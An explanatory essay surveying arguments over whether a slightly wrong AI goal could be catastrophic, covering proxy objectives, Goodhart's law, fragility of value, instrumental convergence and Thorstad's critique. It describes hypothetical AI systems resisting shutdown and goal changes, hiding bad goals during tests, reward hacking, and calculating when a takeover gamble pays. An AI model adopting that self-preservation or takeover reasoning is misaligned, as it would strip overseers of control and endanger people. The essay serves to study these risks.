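# Why a small deviation between an AI system's goals and human goals could be catastrophic

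## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

In AI safety research, misalignment is any difference between the goals an AI system acts on and what the people concerned want. It comes in degrees, and a small amount would surprise almost nobody. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts this but rejects the conclusion that others draw from it. They argue that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task, could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future, even if its goal differed only slightly from ours and it had no wish to harm anyone.

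*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with an old version of the worry, the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because the wish made no exception for food. The modern version took shape between 2008 and 2012. Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless their designers counteracted them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part of it and then optimising hard yields a future of almost no value. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) then stated two theses about goals and intelligence that many later versions of the argument use.

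Reduced to what bears on small errors, the argument has five steps:

1. The goal that a system acts on differs somewhat from what people want.
2. The system optimises strongly, and so pushes the world towards whatever its goal rewards, including at the points where that goal and ours come apart.
3. Most goals also give the system reasons to acquire resources and to avoid interruption, because both help with almost anything.
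4. Humans use those same resources, and humans can interrupt the system.
5. In the conflict that follows, a system far more capable than humans would prevail.

Step 4 is easy to overlook because two goals can look compatible and still conflict. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people still compete for energy.

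Longer versions of the argument begin with premises that the five steps above assume. Thorstad works from a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose first two premises are that powerful, goal-pursuing systems will become feasible by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them.

People fall into three groups over these steps. Some accept every step and think that even a tiny difference at step 1 is enough to lead to the rest. Others think small errors mostly stay small, and they dispute step 2 because they expect a system with a nearly right goal to produce a nearly right world. A third group thinks the danger comes from pursuing a fixed goal without limit. They dispute that steps 2 and 3 hold for every system, because they think these steps fail for one that stops at "enough" or lets people revise its goal.

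### The terms, with a video recommender as the example

A recommender system chooses which videos to show a viewer. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) treat the design of such systems as an alignment problem, because a recommender acts on people's behalf and should do so in line with their values.

Suppose the people concerned want viewers to find videos that are worth their time. This *true objective* includes things nobody wrote down, such as not keeping a teenager up until four in the morning. Treating it as a single objective is a simplification, because viewers, advertisers and the company may want different things. Engineers cannot measure it directly, so they give the system a *proxy objective*, a measurable or learned substitute.

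YouTube has gone through several proxies. Its search and suggestion features at first aimed to increase views. When it changed course, YouTube explained that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks even if viewers then abandoned them. In 2012 the company introduced watch time, reasoning that people who watch more are probably happier with what they found. Views immediately fell by 20%. But people sometimes stay up late watching random videos and regret it, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Because not everyone fills in a survey on every video, the company trained a model on the answers it did get to predict how everyone else would have responded. The resulting proxy, a predicted rating of an experience, is probably much closer to the true objective than a click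 is, but it still isn't the same thing.

To describe the gap formally, let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true worth of showing video $y$ to viewer $x$, and let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the proxy score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference given by $r^*$. Watch time is therefore misspecified if even one viewer would watch the worse of two videos for longer. Nearly every proxy will fail this strict test, but most still work tolerably well. How much the failure matters depends on which videos the system chooses.

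*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how capably a system searches for outcomes that score highly on its objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses a related notion, the range of strategies a system can effectively search, which depends on factors such as its size, its training time and the actions open to it. A recommender that reorders a hundred videos on a front page applies little pressure. One that picks among billions of videos and adapts to each viewer's habits applies much more, and one that could also commission new videos to its own design would apply more still.

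*Goodhart's law* links pressure to the gap. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, and its usual form today is that a measure stops being a good measure once it is made a target. There is more than one way for this to happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that act inside the world they reason about, lists four mechanisms, and two of them matter most here:

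- The proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorers are partly there for other reasons. Drafting basketball players on height alone brings in some tall people who play badly, and ranking by watch time brings in some videos that are merely long.
- A hard search leaves the range in which the correlation held. Among ordinary videos, longer watching may well go with greater satisfaction. Among all the videos that anyone could possibly make, the one that holds a viewer longest may be something closer to a slot machine.

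Neither mechanism always leads to disaster. Let $M$ be the measure and $V$ be what people value. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a strategy that maximises the expected value of $M$ need not maximise the expected value of $V$, even if the two were positively correlated beforehand. It adds that not every proxy turns harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always lower true performance. The outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

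*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the proxy in a way the designers did not want. A recommender could do this without malfunctioning if it learned to favour videos that promise an answer and keep postponing it. Watch time would rise, but viewers would come away annoyed.

The remaining terms concern goals. A *final goal* is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it wants because it helps with something else. ("Wants" is shorthand here for what the system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and doesn't imply feelings.) An ordinary recommender only ranks videos. A vastly more capable system that planned ahead and had total watch time as its final goal would have instrumental goals too, such as knowing what viewers like, having more servers and staying switched on, since it couldn't recommend anything while it was off.

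A system with a very different final goal, such as proving theorems, could use servers and continued operation just as well. Bostrom formulates *instrumental convergence* as the claim that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, better technology and more resources. Several of these amount to *power*, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Step 3 of the argument needs the first half of Bostrom's claim, that agents have reasons to pursue these instrumental goals. The conclusion also requires that a system would act on those reasons far enough to disempower humanity, and Thorstad objects that people often slide from the first claim to the second.

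Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. If it is true, we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent system to reject maximizing watch time as a silly goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could use that skill to count the grains of sand on Boracay or calculate the digits of pi. He thinks the thesis holds even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, because an agent could plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

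The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom allows exceptions (a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a very complicated goal). It doesn't cover which goals a particular way of building AI will tend to produce. Someone can accept the thesis entirely and still expect a system trained on large amounts of human writing and human feedback to end up with goals much like ours.

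### Why no malice is needed

An AI system can do harm as a side effect of pursuing its goal. The watch-time recommender makes people lose sleep because its objective doesn't include sleep, even if no engineer wanted anyone to be tired. A more powerful system can have larger side effects. For example, a planner that needs electricity and land for its project takes them from whoever was using them. Stephen Hawking made this point when he remarked that people who build a dam may flood an anthill without hating ants.

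In other cases harm is part of the plan. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads the literature, proposes millions of untested compounds, and then induces tumours in every living person because that is the fastest way to test them. The harm is deliberate in the sense that the plan depends on it, but nearly everybody shares the goal of curing cancer. The system's goal leaves out the rest of what people want when they ask for a cure. A system that disabled the people who could switch it off would also be using harm as a means to another goal.

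Bostrom makes the general point in a footnote that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. He also argues that good behaviour is hard to interpret, because an agent that wants only digits of pi may cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If its situation changes so that it expects more digits from destroying humanity, it will change its behaviour at once, without any change in its goal.

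### Four meanings of "small deviation"

People on all sides call goals "slightly" wrong, but they do not always mean the same kind of error. At least four kinds can be considered small, each by a different measure.

A goal may leave out something that people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The last two are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system only about the first two. They prove that, under certain conditions, the harm from such omissions grows without limit. Yudkowsky's best-known case, as Grace reports it, is a set of values that lacks only boredom. Such values might favour repeating one perfect moment for ever. When the values are listed, the error looks small because only one is missing.

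A system's goals may also include everything humans value but give some of it slightly the wrong weight. Thorstad's example is a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which humans drink green tea. Pan and colleagues give the more practical example of a traffic controller that should keep both journey times and acceleration low, but penalises acceleration too lightly and so neglects carbon emissions. Omitting a value is the extreme case of this error, where the weight is zero. So an example in which a missing value ruins the future does not show what happens when the same value is present but gets 5% too little weight. Grace raises roughly this objection to the fragility of value.

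A different kind of error occurs when two goals agree in nearly all situations but differ in a few. According to YouTube, viewers' ratings are a good guide for music and entertainment, but a viewer may also be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, which the company does not want to recommend. In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith borrows the writer Scott Alexander's illustration that rival moral theories agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, but recommend wildly different worlds when taken to extremes. "Nearly all" means nearly all of the situations that people have so far met or tested. A system under strong optimisation pressure may bring about situations outside that set, so a low rate of disagreement today is weaker evidence than it seems. Carlsmith says that this is not an airtight argument that a goal has to be exactly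 right, and that someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

Finally, a system may value a means as if it were an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. Perhaps she prefers the taste. Perhaps she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health, in which case a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream, and one that had misread her would go on cooking vegetables. The paper expresses the size of the mistake as a number. Let $r$ be what each state of affairs is worth in itself and $V_*$ what it is worth for the sake of what it can lead to. The system's learned reward is then, up to rescaling, a blend

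$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*,$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A slight error is a small $\beta$. Watch time fits the pattern too, since YouTube adopted it partly as a sign that viewers were happier, and a system that maximises it for its own sake has no reason to stop when the viewers are no longer happy.

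## The view that a small error in goals is enough

The people most closely associated with this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares. Their case addresses how much the future would be worth if a system with a slightly wrong goal steered it, and why a capable system would try to steer it. The second part draws on work by Stephen Omohundro and by Bostrom.

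### What *Value is Fragile* claims

The first half takes its name from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that the future will hold almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by "a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". A goal system here is anything that pushes the world towards some outcomes and away from others, so it could be a civilisation as well as a machine. The essay doesn't define "metamorals", but the word presumably covers the standards people use to criticise and revise their morals. Yudkowsky writes of inheritance because he thinks that good outcomes happen only when something aims for them, and that the information about what to aim for is stored in human brains.

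The thesis allows for a good future that doesn't look human. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and says the future will look like this if things go right. But he expects such a future only if someone who values it has the power to bring it about. If human values are not passed on, he thinks the result will very probably be dull, and his usual example is a universe filled with paperclips.

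The boredom example shows how this could happen. Boredom here means our desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind that lacks only this value looks for the best possible experience and finds it. A person would then want something else, because the experience gets worse with repetition and eventually becomes tedious. For this mind, the hundredth time is exactly as good as the first, so nothing else it could do would be an improvement. It therefore repeats that one experience until the end of time, across as much of space as it can reach.

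Some invented numbers, which are an illustration and don't come from the essay, show how large the loss can be. Suppose the future has room for 1,000 experiences, and there are 1,000 different ones to choose from, with worths spread evenly between 5 and 10 points. To a human, each repetition of an experience is worth half as much as the time before. Having each experience once makes a future worth 7,500 points. The mind without boredom fills all 1,000 places with the best experience and scores 10,000 by its own count. By the human count the total is

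$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots < 20,$$

so more than 99.7% of the worth has gone, even though the mind agreed with us about how good each experience is the first time.

Two more of Yudkowsky's examples work in the same way. One mind values the feelings people enjoy most but not what those feelings are about, so it feels as if it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this second case is possible. In each example, the missing value is a condition on the others. We care about discoveries that are new and real and that someone gets to enjoy, so these values behave more like factors in a product than items in a sum, and if one factor is close to zero, so is the product. Yudkowsky claims only that there is more than one value whose loss would be enough. His later essay *In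 Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of the list, and adds that we might even want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved just these.

The same essay points out that human boredom is more selective than a simple penalty on repetition, since hardly anyone gets bored with breathing. The halving rule in the illustration above leaves out this difficulty. A designer building boredom into a machine would also have to specify what counts as "the same thing".

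### Why a missing value would not come back

Yudkowsky rejects the objection that any successful mind would have boredom because boredom is useful. His argument uses the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Someone facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds should try several, because a later one may be better. But each trial uses up a turn on the best machine found so far, and eventually it is better to stay with that one. An agent that maximises its expected score will explore for as long as exploring raises that score, then repeat its best option. People, however, keep wanting novelty even when they don't expect to find anything better.

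Some commenters on the essay were not persuaded. One objected that a claim about the "vast majority" of possible minds needs some way of weighting them, and that evolution may more easily produce a creature that keeps exploring than one that explores for a while and then stops. Another gave evolved aliens a medium chance of having something like human boredom, but gave a low chance to a paperclip maximiser that grew out of self-improving code. The argument about evolution therefore supports hopes about aliens more than hopes about AI.

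An AI system that lacked one human value would not necessarily protect it as a means to the values it did have. A system that valued only happiness, for example, might not protect freedom, even though free people tend to be happier. The reference article *Complexity of value* argues that freedom is only one way of producing happiness. A powerful system would look for better ones, and the outcome that scores highest is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, without freedom. Freedom and happiness go together in ordinary life because our options are limited, and a system with many more options need not keep them together.

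To notice its mistake, the system would have to judge its values by some standard, and the only one it has contains the same gap. A contributor to the thread compares people who hope that good values will reappear to someone with a random lottery ticket, who can always think of another reason why it will win.

### Slight errors or missing values?

Readers disagree about how much the essay claims. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Grace summarizes the traditional argument as the claim that if our description of the future we want is "even a little bit wrong", most futures that fit it will be worthless. That claim covers small errors in general, but in all of the essay's worked examples, a whole value is missing.

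There is evidence for both readings. The words "detailed" and "reliable" in the thesis suggest that approximate inheritance is not enough, and Yudkowsky also warns about values that are merely "disturbed in the wrong dimension". Carlsmith agrees with Grace that the examples are rather specific sorts of slight difference, but he also quotes a broader claim by Yudkowsky that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of what an AI created from the mutated version would fall rapidly. In a 2013 post on the Institute's blog, Yudkowsky compared a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the person they wanted.

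Yudkowsky does appear to hold the broad claim, but the boredom example doesn't establish it. In the case of the 1,000 experiences, the mind might get bored only slightly less than we do, so that a repetition is worth 60% of the time before, rather than 50% as it is to us. It would then replace the 125 least good experiences with repeats of the best 125. By the human count, that future is worth about 7,440 points out of 7,500, a loss of less than 1%. Getting the strength of boredom somewhat wrong therefore does very little damage compared with the enormous damage of leaving it out. This is one toy case, and other values might behave differently, but it shows that the danger of missing values isn't enough to establish that slight errors are also dangerous.

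The comparisons with bytes and telephone numbers don't show that a small error in goals would be catastrophic, because they assume that goals are just as sensitive to small errors, which is the point in dispute. Changing one digit of a telephone number gives an unrelated number, but changing one pixel of a photograph leaves a photograph of the same thing. Whether a goal is more like the number or the photograph depends on how the system represents the goal and on the kind of error.

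The closest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith has found is that a hard search leaves the range where two measures agree. He spells out the last step, which takes the loss from moderate to nearly total. Suppose the agreement breaks down completely once the search covers every possible arrangement of matter. Then an arrangement's top score on the slightly wrong measure gives no information about its true worth, and our best estimate is the average worth of a random arrangement. A random arrangement of matter is close to worthless, so the optimised one probably is too. The weak point is the assumption that the agreement breaks down completely. If some correlation survives outside the range where the measures agreed, the estimate is above the random average, and the argument doesn't establish how far above.

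Carlsmith also applies the argument to differences between people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with excellent experiences inside a simulation, and on Yudkowsky's account those values would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, but a negative utilitarian's ideal universe might be empty. If any difference in values is fatal under enough optimisation, then most humans are as bad as paperclip maximisers by each other's standards, and nobody could safely hand the universe to anyone else. Carlsmith is clear that Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, but a defender of the argument needs a further assumption to avoid it, such as that human values would converge if people had enough time to reflect. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical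 hypothesis that still lacks a defence.

### Why a system would try to take control

The discussion so far concerns a future that a system with a faulty goal already steers. Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) is about how a system might reach that position. He argues that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. His reasons, which Bostrom restated more cautiously in 2012, do not depend on the robot's goal being chess.

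A chess robot that expects to win more games if it keeps running has a reason to preserve itself, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence. A system has this reason only if its goal concerns the future and the system is useful for achieving it. A robot that could hand over to a better player with the same goal would have no reason to avoid being destroyed.

Bostrom thinks that keeping one's final goals unchanged is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A system's future self will act on whatever goals it has then. If engineers plan to make the chess robot care about draughts, the robot can predict that it will win far fewer games of chess afterwards. It judges this prospect by its current goal, so it counts the change as a loss. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that someone alters to enjoy burning books. Its present self has good reason to prevent the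 alteration, even though its future self would be delighted with it. For the same reason, Yudkowsky doesn't expect a mind without boredom to repair itself. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change its goals, for example to become a more trustworthy partner or because it has preferences about what its own goals should be.

An AI system has a reason to improve itself because better reasoning helps with nearly any plan. A system that can rewrite its own software may find that a week spent becoming a better planner saves many weeks of later work. Bostrom makes a similar point about better technology, which lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. The strength of this reason depends on how much time and other resources the improvement takes. A system that has nearly finished its task, or that can rely on someone else's expertise, has much less to gain.

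The last item on the list is resource acquisition. Computation takes energy and hardware, and physical projects take matter and space. An AI whose goal has no upper limit, such as winning as many chess games as possible, can always achieve more of it with more resources. Even an AI with a modest goal can have some reason to acquire them, since spare capacity guards against failure. Bostrom adds that advanced technology would greatly increase what counts as a resource, because it could turn almost any matter into something useful, including matter that people are using.

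These arguments are informal. Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about a related question, the tendency of optimal behaviour to keep options open.

An ordinary goal can lead to a terrible plan without any of the four reasons. In Russell's cancer example, from *Human Compatible* (2019), the system gives people tumours even though it understands what a cure is. A human researcher would know without being told that such a plan is unacceptable. A more capable system makes the problem worse because it can find and carry out plans that a human team would never have considered.

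*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, makes the same point with an imaginary time machine that resets history until its user gets a result they like. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The user sets the machine so that a reset becomes less likely the further the mother gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly moving it away from the centre.

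The machine also has an emergency button for users who regret a wish, and it resets any history in which someone presses the button. A history in which the user cannot reach the button meets this rule as well as one in which the user is satisfied, so a penalty meant to protect the user can favour disabling the user. Similarly, a system with a reason to avoid interruption can avoid being switched off by behaving well or by making sure that nobody can reach the switch.

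### How the two halves fit together

In 2024, Carlsmith distinguished between what an AI system would do with the world once it controlled it and whether it would try to gain control. The fragility of human values bears most directly on the first question. The answer to the second depends a good deal on how easy a takeover would be, though people often treat slightly wrong values as enough to make a system seize control.

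If taking over would be extremely easy, with many different methods available, the system hardly needs to worry about failure, and it can probably find a method that doesn't involve anything it is strongly averse to doing. Even a system that would get 99% of what it wants in a world run by humans could gain the last 1% by taking over. This argument doesn't require the system's values to be fragile relative to ours, or even to be wrong. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky describes two approaches to alignment, one of which is to build a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and is therefore safe to let run the galaxies without accepting any human attempt to stop it. That would still be a takeover, though a benevolent one. But a system could also have values that rule out seizing power, in which case the argument from easy gains would fail.

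The fragility of value can lead to catastrophe even without instrumental convergence. A government might willingly give an AI system permanent authority because it had behaved well for years. If the system's goal differed from ours in the wrong way and it then optimised hard for that goal, the future could be as empty as in the boredom example, even though the system had never schemed, resisted or taken anything by force.

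The halves depend on each other more when a takeover is difficult. A system then has to compare a risky attempt with what it would get by cooperating. Carlsmith points out that fragility works in both directions: if humans would find the system's ideal future worthless, the system may find ours worthless as well. A simple calculation, again only an illustration, shows how much this could matter. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the system, a failed one 0, and a human-run future $h$. If it cares about nothing else, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success $p$ satisfies

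$$p > h.$$

A system that is 99% satisfied with a human future would gamble only if its chance of success were above 99%. A system that values that future at only 5% would gamble on a 6% chance. The calculation assumes that the system doesn't mind the means and cares only about the final outcome. Carlsmith says that objecting to the means, or valuing something along the way, could hold a system back. He also suggests that people could raise $h$ by making credible commitments to share power, so that AI systems would have a future they find acceptable if they cooperated.

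### The 2025 restatement

In 2009 the typical picture was of a designer who wrote down human values and forgot one. Today's developers instead adjust billions of numbers until a system's output scores well in training, and they never write a list of goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their argument to cover such systems in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers with a long online supplement. They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted, and argue that developers should not expect to get the goals they train for.

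Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors only to leave descendants, and they acquired a taste for sweet food because sugar was a good source of energy. Their descendants invented contraception and sweeteners with almost no energy in them. People today know what selection favoured, but most don't organise their lives around it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. A system may understand what its developers wanted but care about something else that went along with high scores during training. Once it has more options, it can pursue that other thing in forms its developers would never recognise, as people did with sweeteners. The supplement extends the earlier argument about boredom to curiosity, on the grounds that a system could work out the value of new information without enjoying discovery.

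An older essay by Yudkowsky, *Magical Categories*, explains why more training examples might not fix this. Photographs that people have sorted into smiling and not smiling fit an enormous number of different concepts, and nothing in a new photograph marks it as an example of the intended one. The system will learn one of the concepts that fit, and people can tell whether it is the right one only from cases that the training set didn't cover.

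Training may also leave a system without any single clear goal. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Soares predicts that the first such minds will be a tangle of makeshift parts, and that their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve the tensions among those parts when they reflect. Yudkowsky adds that a system can discover a false belief when its predictions fail, but it gets no such signal if its values match ours in training and diverge elsewhere, because it can have the wrong goals even if all its beliefs are true. He therefore expects beliefs to converge on the truth as capabilities grow, while values can drift in any number of directions.

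Carlsmith replies that much of this is true of people as well. Human minds are also tangles of makeshift parts, and human reflection also lacks an outside signal to correct it. Whatever keeps people's values fairly similar might work for some AI systems too, or it might depend on the bodies, genes and upbringing that humans share and AI systems lack. The analogy with evolution is also imperfect, because natural selection could not inspect its results and deliberately correct them, whereas developers can test a system at every stage and retrain it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this will be enough, because a system that understands its situation can behave well in tests even if its goals are wrong, and nobody could try again after a failure with a superintelligent system.

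The argument in the 2025 book relies much less on the error being small. In the boredom example, the mind shares nearly all our values, and one omission ruins the result. In the book, a trained system's goals are likely to be far from what anyone intended, so the future would be bad for humans even if moderately wrong values were survivable. Someone who thinks small errors in goals usually have small effects can still accept this argument. To reject it, they would also have to show that training gets a system's goals nearly right.

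## The view that small errors mostly stay small

People who expect small errors in goals to do little damage also tend to be hopeful that training can get a system's goals nearly right. Grace argues for both claims, but presents her arguments as gaps in the usual case for AI risk that someone may be able to fill. Thorstad separately argues that only a particular and rather extreme kind of misalignment would produce a catastrophe.

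### Differences between people

People would probably still disagree somewhat about what is valuable even if they all reflected for as long as they liked. Grace concludes that "human values" covers a region of possible values rather than a single point. One person might end up in different parts of that region depending on how their reflection went. If an AI system's values fall inside the region, a future it controls should be no worse than one controlled by some other human. Carlsmith raised the same disagreements as a puzzle, because they seem to make people as dangerous to each other as a paperclip maximiser, but Grace treats them as evidence that some differences in values are survivable.

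Grace allows for an exception. If a future shaped by your values would be vastly better than one shaped by anyone else's, and you would otherwise have had some small share in the future, you could lose a great deal to a system with someone else's values. But she thinks anyone in this position should worry about a more general problem than AI.

The main reply is that people with different values live together under conditions that a superintelligence might remove. Someone with strange or cruel values has neighbours who can refuse to cooperate, outvote them or call the police. Grace herself describes a larger region of values that aren't typically human but that incentives can keep in check, and notes that most people who are particularly evil usually do little harm because it isn't in their interest. She thinks this region is probably smaller for more capable creatures. A system that could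 defeat the police has little reason to fear them. Human society is relatively peaceful partly because everyone's power is limited, so that peace is weaker evidence about how similar values need to be when those limits are gone.

Grace writes $d$ for the distance between human goals and the goals that a system gets from training. Predicting disaster requires showing that $d$ exceeds some safe distance, not just that it is above zero, and nobody knows what that safe distance is. She also says she can't describe a slight difference that would be catastrophic. The candidates she considers include a slightly different concept of justice and valuing satisfaction a little too much relative to joy. The one that worries her most is a system that notices how often people leave things alone, concludes that they want the world to stay as it is, and crushes any effort to improve it.

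### What learned faces suggest about learned values

Grace thinks a system that learns human values from many examples would probably make smaller errors than a person writing them down from memory. The person might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A program that has learned from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Grace shows eight unselected portraits from a website that generates pictures of people who don't exist, and says that, although she once saw a face made of neon green goo, almost none of the site's faces are blatantly abnormal.

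In her 2019 essay on fragility, Grace suggests that even written descriptions of human values might be more accurate than the thought experiments imply. In the usual story, a writer spends an hour imagining how a careless designer could go wrong, whereas a hundred people could spend a hundred years on the description. She later adds that people partly learn their own values from examples. If so, an AI system would come to differ from us through a process like the one that makes people differ from each other, and the differences might be similar in size. Developers could also reduce the AI system's differences from us by using more data than any child gets.

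A weakness of the analogy is that a portrait generator and a powerful planner use what they have learned differently. The generator produces images that resemble its examples, while a planner with a learned measure of human values searches for the plan that scores highest on that measure. One commenter on the 2019 essay expected any maximiser to find "bugs" in its model of human morality and exploit them.

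Suppose a system has learned to score 10,000 possible plans and is right about all but one, a terrible plan that it rates above all the others. If it picks a plan at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the terrible one. If it picks the plan with the highest score, it picks the terrible one every time, even though its scores are just as accurate. The direction of the error matters too. If the system had instead underrated one plan, picking the highest score would have done little damage. The portraits are therefore decent evidence that learning can give a close match, but not much evidence about what happens when a system optimises hard for what it has learned.

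Grace also acknowledges that if training accidentally produced a system that only pretended to have the intended goal, its real goal could be almost anything, and $d$ would probably be unacceptably large. She considers a very small $d$ plausible only if developers avoid creating such a system. More examples of good behaviour would not by themselves reveal one.

### Short-term and limited goals

A system has reason to remake the world only if its goal gives enough weight to the distant future. Grace gives the example of a person who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing, and so shouldn't spend their remaining minutes gathering money to invest in better chess. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, is dangerous partly because it cares about all the games it could ever play. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason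 to build systems with very long-term goals.

Grace accepts that long-term goals could still appear, either because people train for them on purpose or because training produces them unexpectedly. A short deadline also makes gathering resources less worthwhile without removing every reason for concern. A robot that someone switches off at move 20 loses its game, so it still has a reason to avoid interruption, though it would have much less reason to disempower humanity permanently.

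A system may also pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to achieve it. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become a more consistent maximiser. More sophisticated systems might be like this too. A system that worked to make Walmart profitable could forecast demand and make strategic plans, yet never consider building nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because its designers didn't give it that pattern of behaviour.

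Whether companies would build such restrained systems depends on what sells. If strict maximisers cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly off, customers will notice minor problems long before any catastrophe and have reason to prefer something else. But a system that does more of the high-level planning saves its owner more work. Grace expects the market to settle on systems that are more goal-directed than would be best for society, because some of the harm falls on people who aren't the customers. She sees no reason, though, to think these systems would be very goal-directed.

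In her 2019 essay, Grace adds that people might have time to correct errors. If AI systems become a large part of the economy without suddenly taking control, people can keep modifying them, changing their roles and building new ones. The outcome then depends on whether people correct the systems' goals faster than the systems gain influence. Corporations and political processes already pursue goals that differ from broad human values, while laws and social pressure push them back toward those values. Grace finds this arrangement fairly alarming, but she doesn't think imperfectly aligned AI would obviously make it worse.

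Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, doubts that such corrections go deep enough. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he describes researchers who work hard to restrict a model's behaviour, only for the restrictions to fail when users switch to Portuguese. He thinks developers mostly patch the misbehaviour they can see without understanding its cause, so they could correct AI systems for years and make little progress on the underlying goals.

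### How much misalignment a catastrophe requires

A system that slightly overvalues green tea counts as misaligned on Thorstad's definition, but nobody would infer from this alone that it will disempower humanity. He compares this to his own interest in money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

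An argument from misalignment to catastrophe therefore needs a stronger condition, and Thorstad offers two. Under *catastrophic underweighting*, a system treats some types of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should. Under *rapid swamping*, it values some other goals so highly that a feasible amount of success at them would outweigh how bad it considers disempowerment to be.

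The two conditions are easier to compare in symbols, which are an addition to Thorstad's account. Let $D$ be how bad the system considers human disempowerment and $D^*$ how bad it ought to consider it. Let $G$ be the most it could gain for its other goals by disempowering people. Underweighting means that $D$ is far below $D^*$, and swamping means that

$$G > D.$$

A system could have exactly the right view of disempowerment and still meet the swamping condition if it saw enough to gain elsewhere.

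Whether the error matters in the green tea example depends on how it adds up. Suppose $D$ is 1,000,000 points and an extra cup of tea is worth 1 point, but the system counts it as 1.05. The system would take control if doing so produced more than about 952,000 extra cups, whereas with the correct value it would require more than 1,000,000. The error changes the system's decision only when the number of extra cups is between those two figures, so it will rarely matter.

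Suppose instead that extra cups are worth nothing but the system counts each as 0.001 points. The error per cup is fifty times smaller than before. But taking control is now worthwhile if it yields more than a billion cups, and a system that could force everyone on Earth to drink one cup would pass that figure in a day. If the total value of tea had a ceiling of 1,000 points, however, no number of cups would be enough. Thorstad is right that a slight error doesn't by itself amount to rapid swamping. Whether a particular error does depends on whether the system's values add up without limit and how much of what it values it could get.

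Thorstad considers the evidence that training might produce such extreme goals. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent that was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. A system may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where there were many of them, then caused deforestation in new environments. Thorstad agrees that errors like these may escape detection, particularly because a system with bad goals may have reason to hide them.

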